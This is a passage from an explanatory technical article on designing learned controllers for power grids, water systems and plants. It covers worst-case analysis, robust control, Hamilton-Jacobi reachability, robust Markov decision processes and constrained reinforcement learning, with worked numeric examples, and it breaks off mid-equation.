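# Worst-case design, adversarial testing and safety constraints for learned controllers of critical infrastructure

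## What is a learned controller, and why is it a special risk in critical infrastructure?

A learned controller, also called a learned policy, is a rule that turns measurements of a physical process into control actions, and whose parameters come from training instead of an engineer's calculation. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Utilities and research groups are trying learned controllers on power grids, industrial plants and cooling systems. These are all cyber-physical systems, in which computers control a physical process through sensors that measure it and actuators, such as pumps and switches, that change it.

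Many of these systems are also safety-critical, meaning a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee, lists power grid control, gas pipelines, water treatment and chemical plants as safety-critical, along with aircraft and nuclear reactors. Specialists commonly advise basing the design of learned controllers for such systems on worst-case analysis, tests that actively search for failures, and explicit safety constraints. They advise this because of how controllers work and the particular ways trained ones fail.

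### The feedback loop

Take a tank that supplies a town with drinking water. The operator has to keep the level above 1 metre, or the pipes lose pressure, and below 5 metres, or the tank overflows. The *state* is whatever one needs to know about the process now in order to predict what it will do next; here it is just the level, h. A sensor gives a *measurement* y of that level, with some error. The *action* u is the pumping rate. The town's consumption d is a *disturbance*, an influence that the controller does not choose. Over a time step of length Δ, in a tank with floor area A, the level changes by the difference between what comes in and what goes out:

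hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (Δ/A)(uₜ − dₜ)

A *policy* π is the rule that picks the action from the measurement, uₜ = π(yₜ). A very simple policy pumps harder the further the level has dropped below a target. A neural network can replace this rule without any other change to the plant. The controller and the system it controls form a *closed loop*, because the pumping rate changes the level, which changes the next measurement, which sets the next pumping rate. Voltage control on a local grid has the same structure. The state is the set of voltages along the lines, the actions are the settings of transformers and inverters, and a cloud passing over a field of solar panels is a disturbance.

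Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and loses pressure when the level falls below 1 metre. Its pump delivers at most 300 cubic metres an hour, and normal demand is 200. If a main bursts and the outflow jumps to 500, the level falls by 2 metres an hour even with the pump at full power. The repair crew has an hour and a half before pressure is lost if the controller had been holding the level at 4 metres, but only fifteen minutes if it had been holding 1.5 metres. No action after the burst can make up the difference, so the safety of the system depends on how the controller managed the level during normal operation.

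### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward,

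J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. As the National Academies committee explains, the training algorithm does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards beforehand and must learn about them through interaction. It tries actions, records what follows, and adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that seems to raise J. For infrastructure the interaction mostly has to happen in a simulator, since few operators would let an untrained network experiment on a live substation. For the tank, the reward might be the electricity bill with a minus sign, less a penalty for every minute outside the limits.

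In this model, the disturbance d is part of P, which makes a burst main one unlikely outcome among many. The limits of 1 and 5 metres are part of r, so crossing them only lowers the reward. The definition doesn't require the policy to survive any particular event or forbid it from crossing any limit, unless somebody adds those requirements.

### Why good average performance does not establish safety

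Pumping water into the base of a tank takes slightly less energy when the tank is low. Suppose that keeping the level at 1.5 metres saves 10 dollars a day, a main bursts once every twenty years on average, and a crew needs an hour to isolate the break. If an engineer builds a simulator from three years of operating records, there is about an 86 percent chance that the records contain no burst. If they contain none, a policy trained in that simulator gets no reward for keeping water in reserve.

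Better data would not necessarily help. Even if the simulator included bursts at exactly the right frequency, the low tank would remain the optimal policy unless the penalty for cutting off the town exceeded twenty years of savings, which is 73,000 dollars without discounting. Optimizing an average allows those savings to offset the harm of an outage, so an algorithm that finds this policy has done its job correctly.

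The National Academies committee found that current machine-learning components rest on "statistical assumptions that discount rare events", so nobody can count on them to work equally well in every situation a plant may meet. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar where Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy, while safety engineers have cared about the worst case. He also complained that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business. For a plant, that would mean logs of competent people keeping things normal, which is close to the opposite of what a controller needs to learn about emergencies.

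A further problem is that a controller's actions help determine the next state, and therefore its next input, whereas an image classifier's answer has no influence on the next picture. *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) expresses this with d^π, the average distribution of states over the whole task when policy π is in charge. Changing π also changes d^π. So a high score on states that human operators produced does not show that the network will perform well on the states its own actions produce.

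Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert, shows how a controller's mistakes can compound. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, and each step in a bad state adds one unit of loss. If the policy recovered immediately after every mistake, the expected loss would be about εH. But a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the training data offer no guidance and the policy never recovers. A first mistake at step t then adds a loss of H − t for the remaining steps, and summing ε(H − t) over all t gives roughly εH²/2. With one decision a minute for a day (H = 1,440) and one mistake in ten thousand decisions, the expected time in a bad state is about nine seconds if the policy recovers immediately and about an hour and three quarters if it never does.

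Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that min{H, εH²} is also the most that such a copy can lose, up to a constant, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) recounts. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents a remedy called DAGGER, which runs the half-trained policy, collects the expert's answers for the states it reaches, adds them to the data and trains again. Under suitable conditions, the loss then grows only in proportion to H. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat the H² barrier, even one that can query the expert during training. The two results are compatible because the linear bound is useful only where the loss from a single mistake is limited.

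How dangerous this is depends on the plant's physics. In the water tank, a wrong pumping rate for one minute moves the level by at most 5 centimetres, and the next measurement reveals the error. A grid close to voltage collapse has no such margin for error. Reinforcement learning avoids the simplest form of this problem because the policy trains in states that its own actions have produced. But it trains on a simulator's physics, and where the real plant differs, the loop can drift into states that training never visited. Frueh quotes Dietterich as saying that machine-learning systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty."

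### Three errors in a hundred and one in a billion

The National Academies committee defines safety risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when that risk is below what society will tolerate. Where one failure can black out a region or release a toxic gas, the tolerable frequency of failure is very low.

The National Academies committee uses image recognition to show how far machine learning is from such levels. The best algorithm it cites correctly labels 97.0 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark. That 3 percent error rate is thirty million times the common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component, which is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

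The comparison is loose, because ImageNet counts errors per picture, engineers often state failure targets per hour of operation, and mislabelling a photograph is not the same as mishandling a valve. The committee's source for the 97.0 percent figure also dates from 2019. But even an algorithm with a tenth of the errors would have an error rate three million times the baseline. Ordinary testing also cannot show that a failure rate is below one in a billion. Establishing that with 95 percent confidence requires about three billion independent trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial per second.

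The committee proposes closing the gap through the design of the whole system, because existing machine-learning methods cannot close it alone. It suggests fault detection, extra sensors of a different type, and components that output uncertainty estimates so that the system can switch to a fallback when uncertainty is high. According to Frueh, George Pappas, the control theorist who chaired the committee, called safety filters and guardrails "the most immediate challenge that we face."

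If the learned part errs three times in a hundred, the safeguard may miss no more than one in thirty million of those errors. Most of the proof of safety must therefore come from the safeguard rather than the neural network. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, which would not hold if a stuck level sensor misled both. Using self-reported uncertainty to detect unfamiliar conditions also depends on assumptions about the training data that nobody can check before deployment, as the National Academies committee concedes.

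Each part of a conventional design comes with a written functional specification that an inspector can test it against. The committee observes that for a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples. Those examples may show the tank behaving well in thousands of cases without including the rule "the level never falls below 1 metre". Pappas described a related difference in habits: safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system may operate until they can vouch for it, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works everywhere.

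### Where the three-part recommendation comes from

The advice to combine worst-case analysis, a search for failures and explicit constraints is a composite of four sources from the same research community. The first is the National Academies study. The second is *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals for a funding programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with two philanthropic partners. The third, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), summarises discussions among researchers from that programme and others at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The fourth, *Control for Societal-scale Challenges* (2023), is a road map for control engineering from the IEEE Control Systems Society, edited by Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas.

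Support for worst-case analysis is broad but qualified. The National Academies committee wants learned components to stay accurate under a known range of disturbances, and wants engineers to verify their accuracy across the entire operating domain. NSF asked for robustness to extreme events, but warned applicants that proving safety for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible", and that the evidence would often have to come from data generated in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments. Testing in pessimistic environments provides weaker assurance than a proof. The workshop participants thought training should serve both worst-case and statistical guarantees. *Science of Safe AI* describes worst-case guarantees as stronger, but hard to obtain for large systems and dependent on assumptions about the environment. Statistical guarantees are more feasible but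 may miss rare events.

*Science of Safe AI* is the most direct source on actively searching for failures. It describes falsification, the automated search for a scenario in which a system violates its specification, as a way to find rare scenarios with critical consequences in cyber-physical systems. It also lists adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, among the prevailing methods, but says the attacks researchers use are often narrow and artificial. NSF lends some support by saying that a fixed test set gives only limited assurance. However, its programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so it is not a source on defence against hackers. The "adversary" in an adversarial test is a search procedure, not a person trying to harm the plant.

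The case for explicit constraints has the most support. NSF required every applicant to state the complete system's safety property precisely, name the environmental assumptions under which it holds, and explain how to check it. *Science of Safe AI* notes that control engineers have historically defined safety as keeping the state inside a safe set, such as keeping a quadrotor from hitting the ceiling. The National Academies committee lists guardrails for specific variables and operating scenarios as a research need. The road map that Annaswamy and colleagues edited has a section on guaranteeing safety, another on verifying learning-based control for safety-critical uses, and a chapter on validation and testbeds.

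The four documents are not independent opinions, because the people behind them overlap. Pappas chaired the National Academies committee, co-edited the road map and took part in the workshop, and two of the NSF officials responsible for the funding programme also attended the workshop. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but the documents are better evidence of what one community of specialists considers promising than of whether the methods work on a real grid or plant.

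Within that community, participants at the 2025 workshop also worried that exaggerating the worst case could produce systems so cautious that they become less safe. For example, a grid controller that disconnects customers whenever a fault might conceivably follow will cause the outages it is meant to prevent.

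## What does it mean to design a controller for the worst case?

Control engineers learned in the 1970s that a controller can be optimal on average and still fail after a tiny change in the system it controls. The standard optimal design was then the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. Its model assumes a linear system, in which doubling every input doubles every effect, with random noise acting on both the system and its sensors. A Kalman filter estimates the system's state from the noisy measurements, and a feedback law multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers called gains. If the model is exactly right, this controller minimises the average of a penalty that grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort.

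No model is exactly right, so engineers also look at the *stability margin*, which is how far the real plant can differ from the model before the closed loop becomes unstable and errors grow without limit. When sensors measure every state variable directly and no filter is needed, the optimal design is guaranteed to stay stable even if the actuators respond with just over half the strength the model assumes. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no margin is guaranteed once the filter is in the loop.

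His proof is a small counterexample with two state variables, one actuator and one sensor. Let m be the real strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model, so that m = 1 is a perfect match. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the weight on errors relative to control effort in the cost function, and σ is the intensity of the noise driving the system. If both equal 1, then d·f is about 17.9, and the loop becomes unstable once the actuator is 5.6 percent stronger than modeled. If both equal 10,000, the loop becomes unstable once the actuator is a hundredth of a percent stronger. Engineers of the time often raised q and σ on purpose, believing that this made a design less sensitive to errors.

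The counterexample shows that an LQG design can be fragile, not that every one is, and Doyle's practical advice was to check the margins of each. Minimising the average cost makes a controller cope with noise, because noise varies in the model, but it doesn't reward tolerating a change in the actuator's strength, which the model holds fixed. Likewise, a learned policy that maximises its expected reward in a simulator where the pump always delivers its rated flow isn't rewarded for tolerating a weaker pump.

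### The uncertainty set and the min-max problem

Robust control, the field that took up this problem in the 1980s, makes the possible deviations part of the design. The engineer writes down an uncertainty set D, the range of disturbances and model errors that the controller must withstand, and then looks for the policy whose worst result over that set is the best available:

minimise over π the maximum over d in D of C(π, d),

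where C is the cost of running policy π when d occurs. In Doyle's example, D might contain every actuator strength between 70 and 130 percent of the nominal value. Any controller that becomes unstable somewhere in that range has an infinite worst-case cost and drops out.

The engineer commits to a policy first, and the maximisation then finds the member of D that gives that policy the highest cost. That cost is therefore a guaranteed upper bound for every member of D, but not for anything outside the set. Textbooks describe this as a game between the controller and an opponent who picks d, which is a way of checking every member of D at once. Adversarial training approximately solves the same min-max problem.

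### H-infinity control

For linear systems, the classical worst-case method is H-infinity control. It measures the size of a signal by its energy, the sum of its squares over time. If w is the disturbance and z is the error that the engineer cares about, the H-infinity norm of the closed loop is the largest possible ratio between the two:

γ = max over all w of ‖z‖ / ‖w‖.

This ratio equals the greatest amplification that the loop applies to a sine wave of any frequency. H-infinity control means choosing the controller that makes γ as small as possible. The small-gain theorem then converts γ into a stability margin. The loop remains stable under any stable unmodelled effect that feeds z back into w with an amplification below 1/γ.

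A system with a single state variable shows how this works. Let

x′ = 1.2x + u + w,

where x′ is the state one step later. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20 percent per step, as the temperature can in a reactor whose chemical reaction releases heat. The feedback law u = −kx turns this into x′ = (1.2 − k)x + w, and the largest amplification from w to x is 1/(1 − |1.2 − k|). With k = 0.4 the amplification is 5, so the loop tolerates unmodelled effects with a gain below 0.2. In particular, the growth factor could really be 1.39 instead of 1.2 and the loop would still be stable. The H-infinity optimum is k = 1.2, which lowers the amplification to 1 and raises the tolerance to 1.

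Pumps, valves and transformers have hard limits, as do the quantities they regulate, and this design does not directly account for either kind of limit. At x = 4 it requires a control action of −4.8. If the cooling valve can only deliver actions between −1 and 1, it reaches its limit once |x| exceeds 0.83, and the linear calculation no longer describes the plant. A bound on energy ratios also does not directly show whether the state will cross a particular threshold, such as the temperature at which a vessel ruptures.

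### Reachability as a game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability builds hard limits into the problem and computes the states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does within its bounds. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A function g(x) is positive where the state is acceptable and falls to zero at the edge of the unsafe region. The controller picks actions to maximise the smallest value of g along the whole trajectory, while an opponent picks disturbances to minimise it. The value function V(x) is that smallest value when both play optimally from x. A negative V(x) means that the opponent can force a failure from x, even if the plant currently looks healthy.

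A game also needs a rule about what each player knows when it acts. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) states the standard rule, which lets the disturbance react to the current control action but not anticipate future ones. This gives the modeled disturbance a slight advantage over any real one, which makes the result cautious.

In continuous time, V solves a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. For a system that moves in steps, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give an equivalent recursion that runs backwards from the final step K:

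V(x, K) = g(x)

V(x, k) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′, k + 1) }.

A state is safe at step k if it is acceptable now and if some action leads to a safe state at step k + 1 under every allowed disturbance.

The system x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with the limit |x| ≤ 5, control |u| ≤ 1 and disturbance |w| ≤ 0.2, illustrates this calculation. Here g(x) = 5 − |x|. At the final step, every state with |x| ≤ 5 is safe. One step earlier, a state x near the upper limit needs full braking, u = −1, and the worst disturbance is +0.2. The next state is then 1.2x − 0.8, which stays within 5 only if x is at most 4.83. The boundary is 4.69 with two steps to go, 4.40 with five and 4.16 with ten, and it approaches 4 as the number of steps grows.

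A short calculation gives the same answer. Let W be the bound on the disturbance and suppose that the safe set is |x| ≤ r. From x = r, full braking against the worst disturbance must not push the state past r:

1.2r − 1 + W ≤ r, which gives r = (1 − W)/0.2.

With W = 0.2, the largest safe set is |x| ≤ 4. States with |x| between 4 and 5 are within the limit but outside the safe set. From x = 4.1, the worst disturbance carries the state past 5 on the thirteenth step even under full braking, so an alarm set at 5 would sound long after the controller could have prevented the violation.

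The calculation also shows which actions are allowed in each state. At x = 4, only u = −1 keeps the state in the safe set. At x = 3, any u from −1 to 0.2 is safe, and when |x| is below about 2.33, every action the valve can deliver is safe.

| Disturbance bound W | Largest safe set | States where every action is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 to 5 | −3.33 to 3.33 |
| 0.2 | −4 to 4 | −2.33 to 2.33 |
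| 0.4 | −3 to 3 | −1.33 to 1.33 |
| 0.6 | −2 to 2 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| 0.8 | −1 to 1 | none |
| 0.9 | none | none |

Doubling W from 0.2 to 0.4 shrinks the safe set from r = 4 to r = 3. The set vanishes when W passes about 0.83, even though the formula still gives a positive r there, because a safe set must also be wide enough to absorb one disturbance from its centre. This requires r to be at least W. At W = 0.9 the formula gives r = 0.5, but a single disturbance can move the state from 0 to 0.9. No controller, learned or otherwise, can guarantee safety in that plant without a stronger valve or a smaller disturbance.

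### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning describes a plant by transition probabilities P, not by bounds on a disturbance. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single P with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of candidates and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the central result, the robust Bellman equation:

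v(s) = max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Here v(s) is the total reward that the controller can guarantee from state s. Without the minimum over P, this is the ordinary Bellman equation behind most reinforcement learning. An algorithm can solve it by starting from any guess for v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

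In applications, according to Grand-Clément, 𝒫 typically contains every set of probabilities within some distance of an estimate from data. In the town water tank example, keeping the level low saves 10 dollars a day but leaves little reserve if a main bursts. Three years of records without a burst give an estimated burst probability of zero. If the engineer allows the hourly probabilities to change by a total of 0.001, counting both increases and decreases, the least favourable model can contain a burst every 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Keeping the tank low then stops being optimal once the penalty for an outage exceeds about 830 dollars, compared with 73,000 dollars under the true rate of one burst in twenty years.

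This policy is safer because its model is far too pessimistic, and the result depends heavily on how the engineer measures the distance between models. One popular measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is in its usual form infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an event to which the estimate gives zero probability, so a set built on it would exclude the burst. A robust Markov decision process also still averages over random outcomes within the worst model, so it can still accept some risk of an outage in exchange for savings. Reachability cannot make that trade, because its value function records only how close the trajectory comes to failure.

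The equation requires rectangularity, which means that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state independently of the others. Real errors are seldom independent in this way. A worn pump is worn at every water level, but a rectangular set includes plants whose pump is worn only when the tank is low. Ou and Bi (2024) note in their review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that this assumption makes the problem tractable and has a reputation for conservatism.

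Grand-Clément shows that without this restriction on the uncertainty set, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems. The proof shows that an efficient way to compute this worst case in general would also efficiently solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a well-known hard problem that asks whether a round trip through a network can visit every node exactly once.

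Worst-case sets can also remove the benefit of learning during operation. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the controller does not know which is which. A policy with memory can try one at random, observe the result and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9 it guarantees a return of 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees only 2.37. If the engineer adds every mixture of the two possibilities to the set, the opponent can pick a plant in which both actions are equally likely to lead to either state. There is then nothing to learn, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. Adding the mixtures makes simple policies without memory optimal, but in this example it reduces the guaranteed return by nearly half.

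### Lost performance and the choice of the set

Worst-case design can reduce a plant's everyday performance to prepare for events that may never come. The size of the loss depends on where the engineer applies the worst case. A controller that optimises for the worst case at every moment is conservative everywhere. If the engineer instead uses the worst case only to compute the safe set, any policy may run the plant inside it, including one trained for average reward. In the example with W = 0.2, such a policy can choose any action over more than half of the safe set, and its choices narrow gradually towards the edge.

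The loss still grows with the size of the uncertainty set, and someone has to choose that size. If W is too large, the plant wastes capacity or no safe set exists. If W is too small, the problem is worse because the calculation gives no sign of it. Suppose an engineer computes the safe set with W = 0.2, but the disturbance can reach 0.4. From x = 4, which is in the computed safe set, the state can go to 4.2, 4.44, 4.73 and then 5.07, crossing the limit on the fourth step despite full braking. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues describe the same dilemma for robots that learn in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Too many constraints hurt performance, but less cautious constraints learned from data may not preserve safety if they are inaccurate.

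*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and colleagues, 2017) proposes learning the bound while the system operates. The method fits a Gaussian process to the differences between what the model predicted and what the system did. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar, which is narrow near the data and wide far from it. The method uses these error bars to set a range for the disturbance at each state, and the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis then computes a new safe set from those ranges. In the example, an operator could begin with W = 0.4 and stay within 3, then extend that limit to 4 once the data supported W = 0.2. The method in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* also starts from a conservative safe set and revises it as the robot gathers information about its own dynamics.

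The range that Fisac and colleagues compute is correct with a chosen probability p at any single state, which is a weaker guarantee than being correct at all states at once. If p were 95 percent and a trajectory passed through 100 states with independent errors, the chance that every range was correct would be 0.6 percent. Errors at neighbouring states are not independent, so the real chance is higher, but it is still below p. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) instead gives a deterministic bound on the prediction error. This bound is more conservative, and using more data to tighten it slows down the computation. It also assumes that the disturbance belongs to a particular family of functions, which the engineer again has to choose.

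A version of the same result holds for robust Markov decision processes. Grand-Clément notes that if the engineer builds the set of models 𝒫 from data, the policy achieves its guaranteed reward with at least the probability that 𝒫 contains the true model.

None of these methods can learn about a disturbance that has not happened. If W is set to the largest disturbance in three years of hourly records, and the hours are statistically interchangeable, the next three years will contain, on average, about one hour that exceeds it. That bound is useful for fluctuations in demand but poor for burst mains, so engineers have to add rare events to the set by judgement. Grid operators already do this when they plan for the sudden loss of any single line or generator, whether or not it has ever failed. Learning from data is still a good way to refine the part of the uncertainty set that covers ordinary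 disturbances, and it can recover much of the performance that a cautious first guess sacrifices.

### Computation with many state variables

The exact calculation was easy in the example because the system had only one state variable. Standard solvers for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability store V on a grid of points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial overview, calls direct application intractable in most cases for this reason. Givens and colleagues used 81 points per variable for a collision problem with three variables, which makes about 530,000 points. Six variables at the same resolution would need 280 billion points, and thirteen would need more than 10²⁴. Even a modest power grid has far more than thirteen voltages.

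A large system can be broken into pieces that a solver analyses separately. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) does this by treating some state variables as disturbances. It proves that the approximation errs on the cautious side and demonstrates it on a four-variable model of a plane. This caution can make the safe sets smaller than necessary. Suppose two copies of the example system each receive 0.05 times the state of the other. A neighbour with a limit of 5 then acts as an extra disturbance of up to 0.25, so W rises from 0.2 to 0.45 and each safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 2.75. An analysis of both systems together would find them safe at least up to 3.2, since a neighbour that stays in its own safe set never gets near 5. Decomposition therefore suits plants whose parts interact weakly. Where the danger comes from the interaction,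 as in a cascade of line failures, treating each neighbour as a worst-case disturbance may leave no safe set at all.

The other option is to replace the grid with a neural network, an approach that *DeepReach* (2020) introduced. The algorithm samples states at random, measures how much the network's V violates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. The amount of computation therefore no longer depends directly on the number of grid points. But the approximation has errors of its own, and training penalises errors that make the controller too cautious and errors that label a doomed state as safe equally.

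Givens and colleagues measured how often this happens in an encounter between two aircraft, described with six variables, using a three-variable grid solution for the correct values. A cautious network should put V at or below its true value everywhere. DeepReach did so at 47 percent of states, and MADR, a 2025 successor that adds simulated trajectories to the training, did so at 53 percent. Their own method, ConDR, whose training pushes errors towards caution with a small margin, reached 99 percent. The share of unsafe states that the network labelled safe fell from 1.2 percent with DeepReach to 0.06 percent with ConDR.

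These are large improvements, but the aircraft still collided in closed-loop tests. Givens and colleagues started it from states that the grid solution had shown to be safe and let the network override the pilot when V fell to zero. Against a trained pursuer, the aircraft collided in 16 percent of trials without the override, 9.8 percent with DeepReach's override and 7.8 percent with ConDR's. An exact value function would have prevented nearly all of these collisions. The theorem behind ConDR holds for the exact solution of its modified equation, which a trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 samples to bound the error, but these support a bound for only 99 percent of the sampled region.

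Feng and colleagues scaled the approach up to 80 variables, where their network wrongly classified as safe about 2 percent of the states that lead to failure. They could measure this error only because the 80-variable system splits into simple parts with a known solution, so the result is only weak evidence about tightly coupled plants. In a harder test, a drone with thirteen variables had to fly through a gate. The network classified 3.73 percent of the state space as safe, and a statistical check confirmed 3.65 percent. These percentages are small because, from most random starting states, gravity pulls the drone past its speed limit whatever the controller does. The same check could not confirm any part of the safe sets from a rival 2025 method or from a reinforcement learning baseline. The check confirms a set if, with near-certain confidence, at most 1 percent of its states lead to failure.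 That limit is ten million times the one-in-a-billion baseline for safety-critical systems.

Feng and colleagues also tried their method on a small radio-controlled car, which completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision. Without the safety override, it crashed three times on the first lap. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) trained a network to recompute the safe set in real time as obstacles move. Their guarantee is also probabilistic, and so far they have tested the method only in simulation. A grid operator would need something similar, since switching a line in or out changes the system for which the safe set was computed.

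Searching for a network's mistakes and retraining on them also has limits. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) points out that in systems with many variables, an adversarial search may cover only a small part of the region where failures lie. The evidence for neural reachability comes from aircraft, cars, drones and abstract networks, not from power grids or industrial plants. For now, if a system has a handful of state variables, engineers can compute a safe set that holds against every disturbance in the chosen range. If it has dozens, they have to accept either a smaller set from decomposition or a statistical estimate from a neural network.

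## How are safety constraints imposed on a controller that learns?

To keep a learned controller inside the safe set, engineers can write the limits into the training problem, so that the network learns to respect them, or put a safety filter between the network and the actuators, which replaces dangerous actions while the plant runs. The limits that researchers use in training mostly apply to averages, so the two approaches give very different assurances.

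### Limits on expected cost

The standard way to include a limit in training is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and reward of the ordinary model and adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The learner then has to

maximise J(π) subject to Jc(π) ≤ d, where Jc(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Jc is the expected total of the cost c when running policy π. On a power grid, c could be 1 in the step when a blackout begins and 0 in every other step.

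If the safety constraint is kept separate from the reward, the engineer doesn't have to guess a penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1 for leaving the zone, the robot ran the circle and did not stay in the zone. With a weight of 5, it avoided the penalty but never learned to earn any reward.

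A limit on expected cost can allow a policy that is likely to cause a blackout. If a blackout has a cost of 1 and the limit is d = 0.01, a policy with a 1 percent chance of a blackout in each episode meets the limit. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Keeping that chance to 1 percent would require a limit of about 0.0001. Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that is certain to black out the grid at that step also meets the limit of 0.01.

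The best policy under such a limit also tends to take all the risk the limit allows. In the water tank example, keeping the level low saves 10 dollars a day but causes an outage whenever a main bursts, about once in twenty years. Suppose the operator accepts one outage per hundred years on average. Always keeping the tank low would cause five, and always keeping it full would prevent them all but save nothing. If we ignore refill time, the policy with the highest reward keeps the tank low on a randomly chosen fifth of all days. It saves 730 dollars a year and causes an average of one outage per hundred years, the most the operator accepts.

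Researchers have also studied stricter limits. A chance constraint bounds the probability that an episode contains any violation. In the blackout example, this is equivalent to limiting the expected cost without discounting, which equals that probability. The two limits differ when violations vary in length or size. For example, a policy that lets voltage go out of range for 240 steps in every tenth episode, and never in the others, has an average cost of 24 steps per episode but a violation probability of 10 percent. A state-wise constraint requires every state in an episode to stay within its limits, which is what a safe set provides.

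### The Lagrangian method

A common way to train under an expected-cost limit is to put a price ν on each unit of cost and let the algorithm find the right price. The policy maximises

J(π) − ν (Jc(π) − d),

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the price:

ν ← max{ 0, ν + α (Jc(π) − d) }.

The penalty weight ν, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The learning rate α controls how fast ν changes.

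A full tank pays off only once the price of an outage, ν, passes 73,000 dollars. Suppose ν starts at zero and α is 100,000. With the tank low, outages exceed the limit by 0.04 a year, so the price rises by 4,000 dollars a round and the policy breaks the limit for the first 19 rounds. The policy then fills the tank, which brings outages to 0.01 a year below the limit. The price now falls by 1,000 dollars a round, and after four rounds a low tank pays off again. From then on, the policy breaks the limit in one round out of five.

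Achiam and colleagues saw a less regular version of this with the four-legged robot. Under the Lagrangian method, it stayed roughly within its limit until about round 350, when it learned to run. The quantity being limited then rose faster than the penalty could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty kept a simpler robot within its limit from the start, but could also greatly reduce its reward. The method is meant to produce a policy that meets the limit by the end of training, but not necessarily during it.

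Each update also needs an estimate of Jc. If the true blackout rate is 1 percent, 2,500 episodes give an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and about 25 of those episodes end in a blackout. A simulator can run these episodes, but no operator would accept that many blackouts on a real grid.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Safe exploration means avoiding harm during learning as well as after it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, pursues this by checking the limit before each change to the policy. In round k it looks for the new policy π that will

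maximise E[ A(s, a) ] subject to Jc(πₖ) + E[ Ac(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

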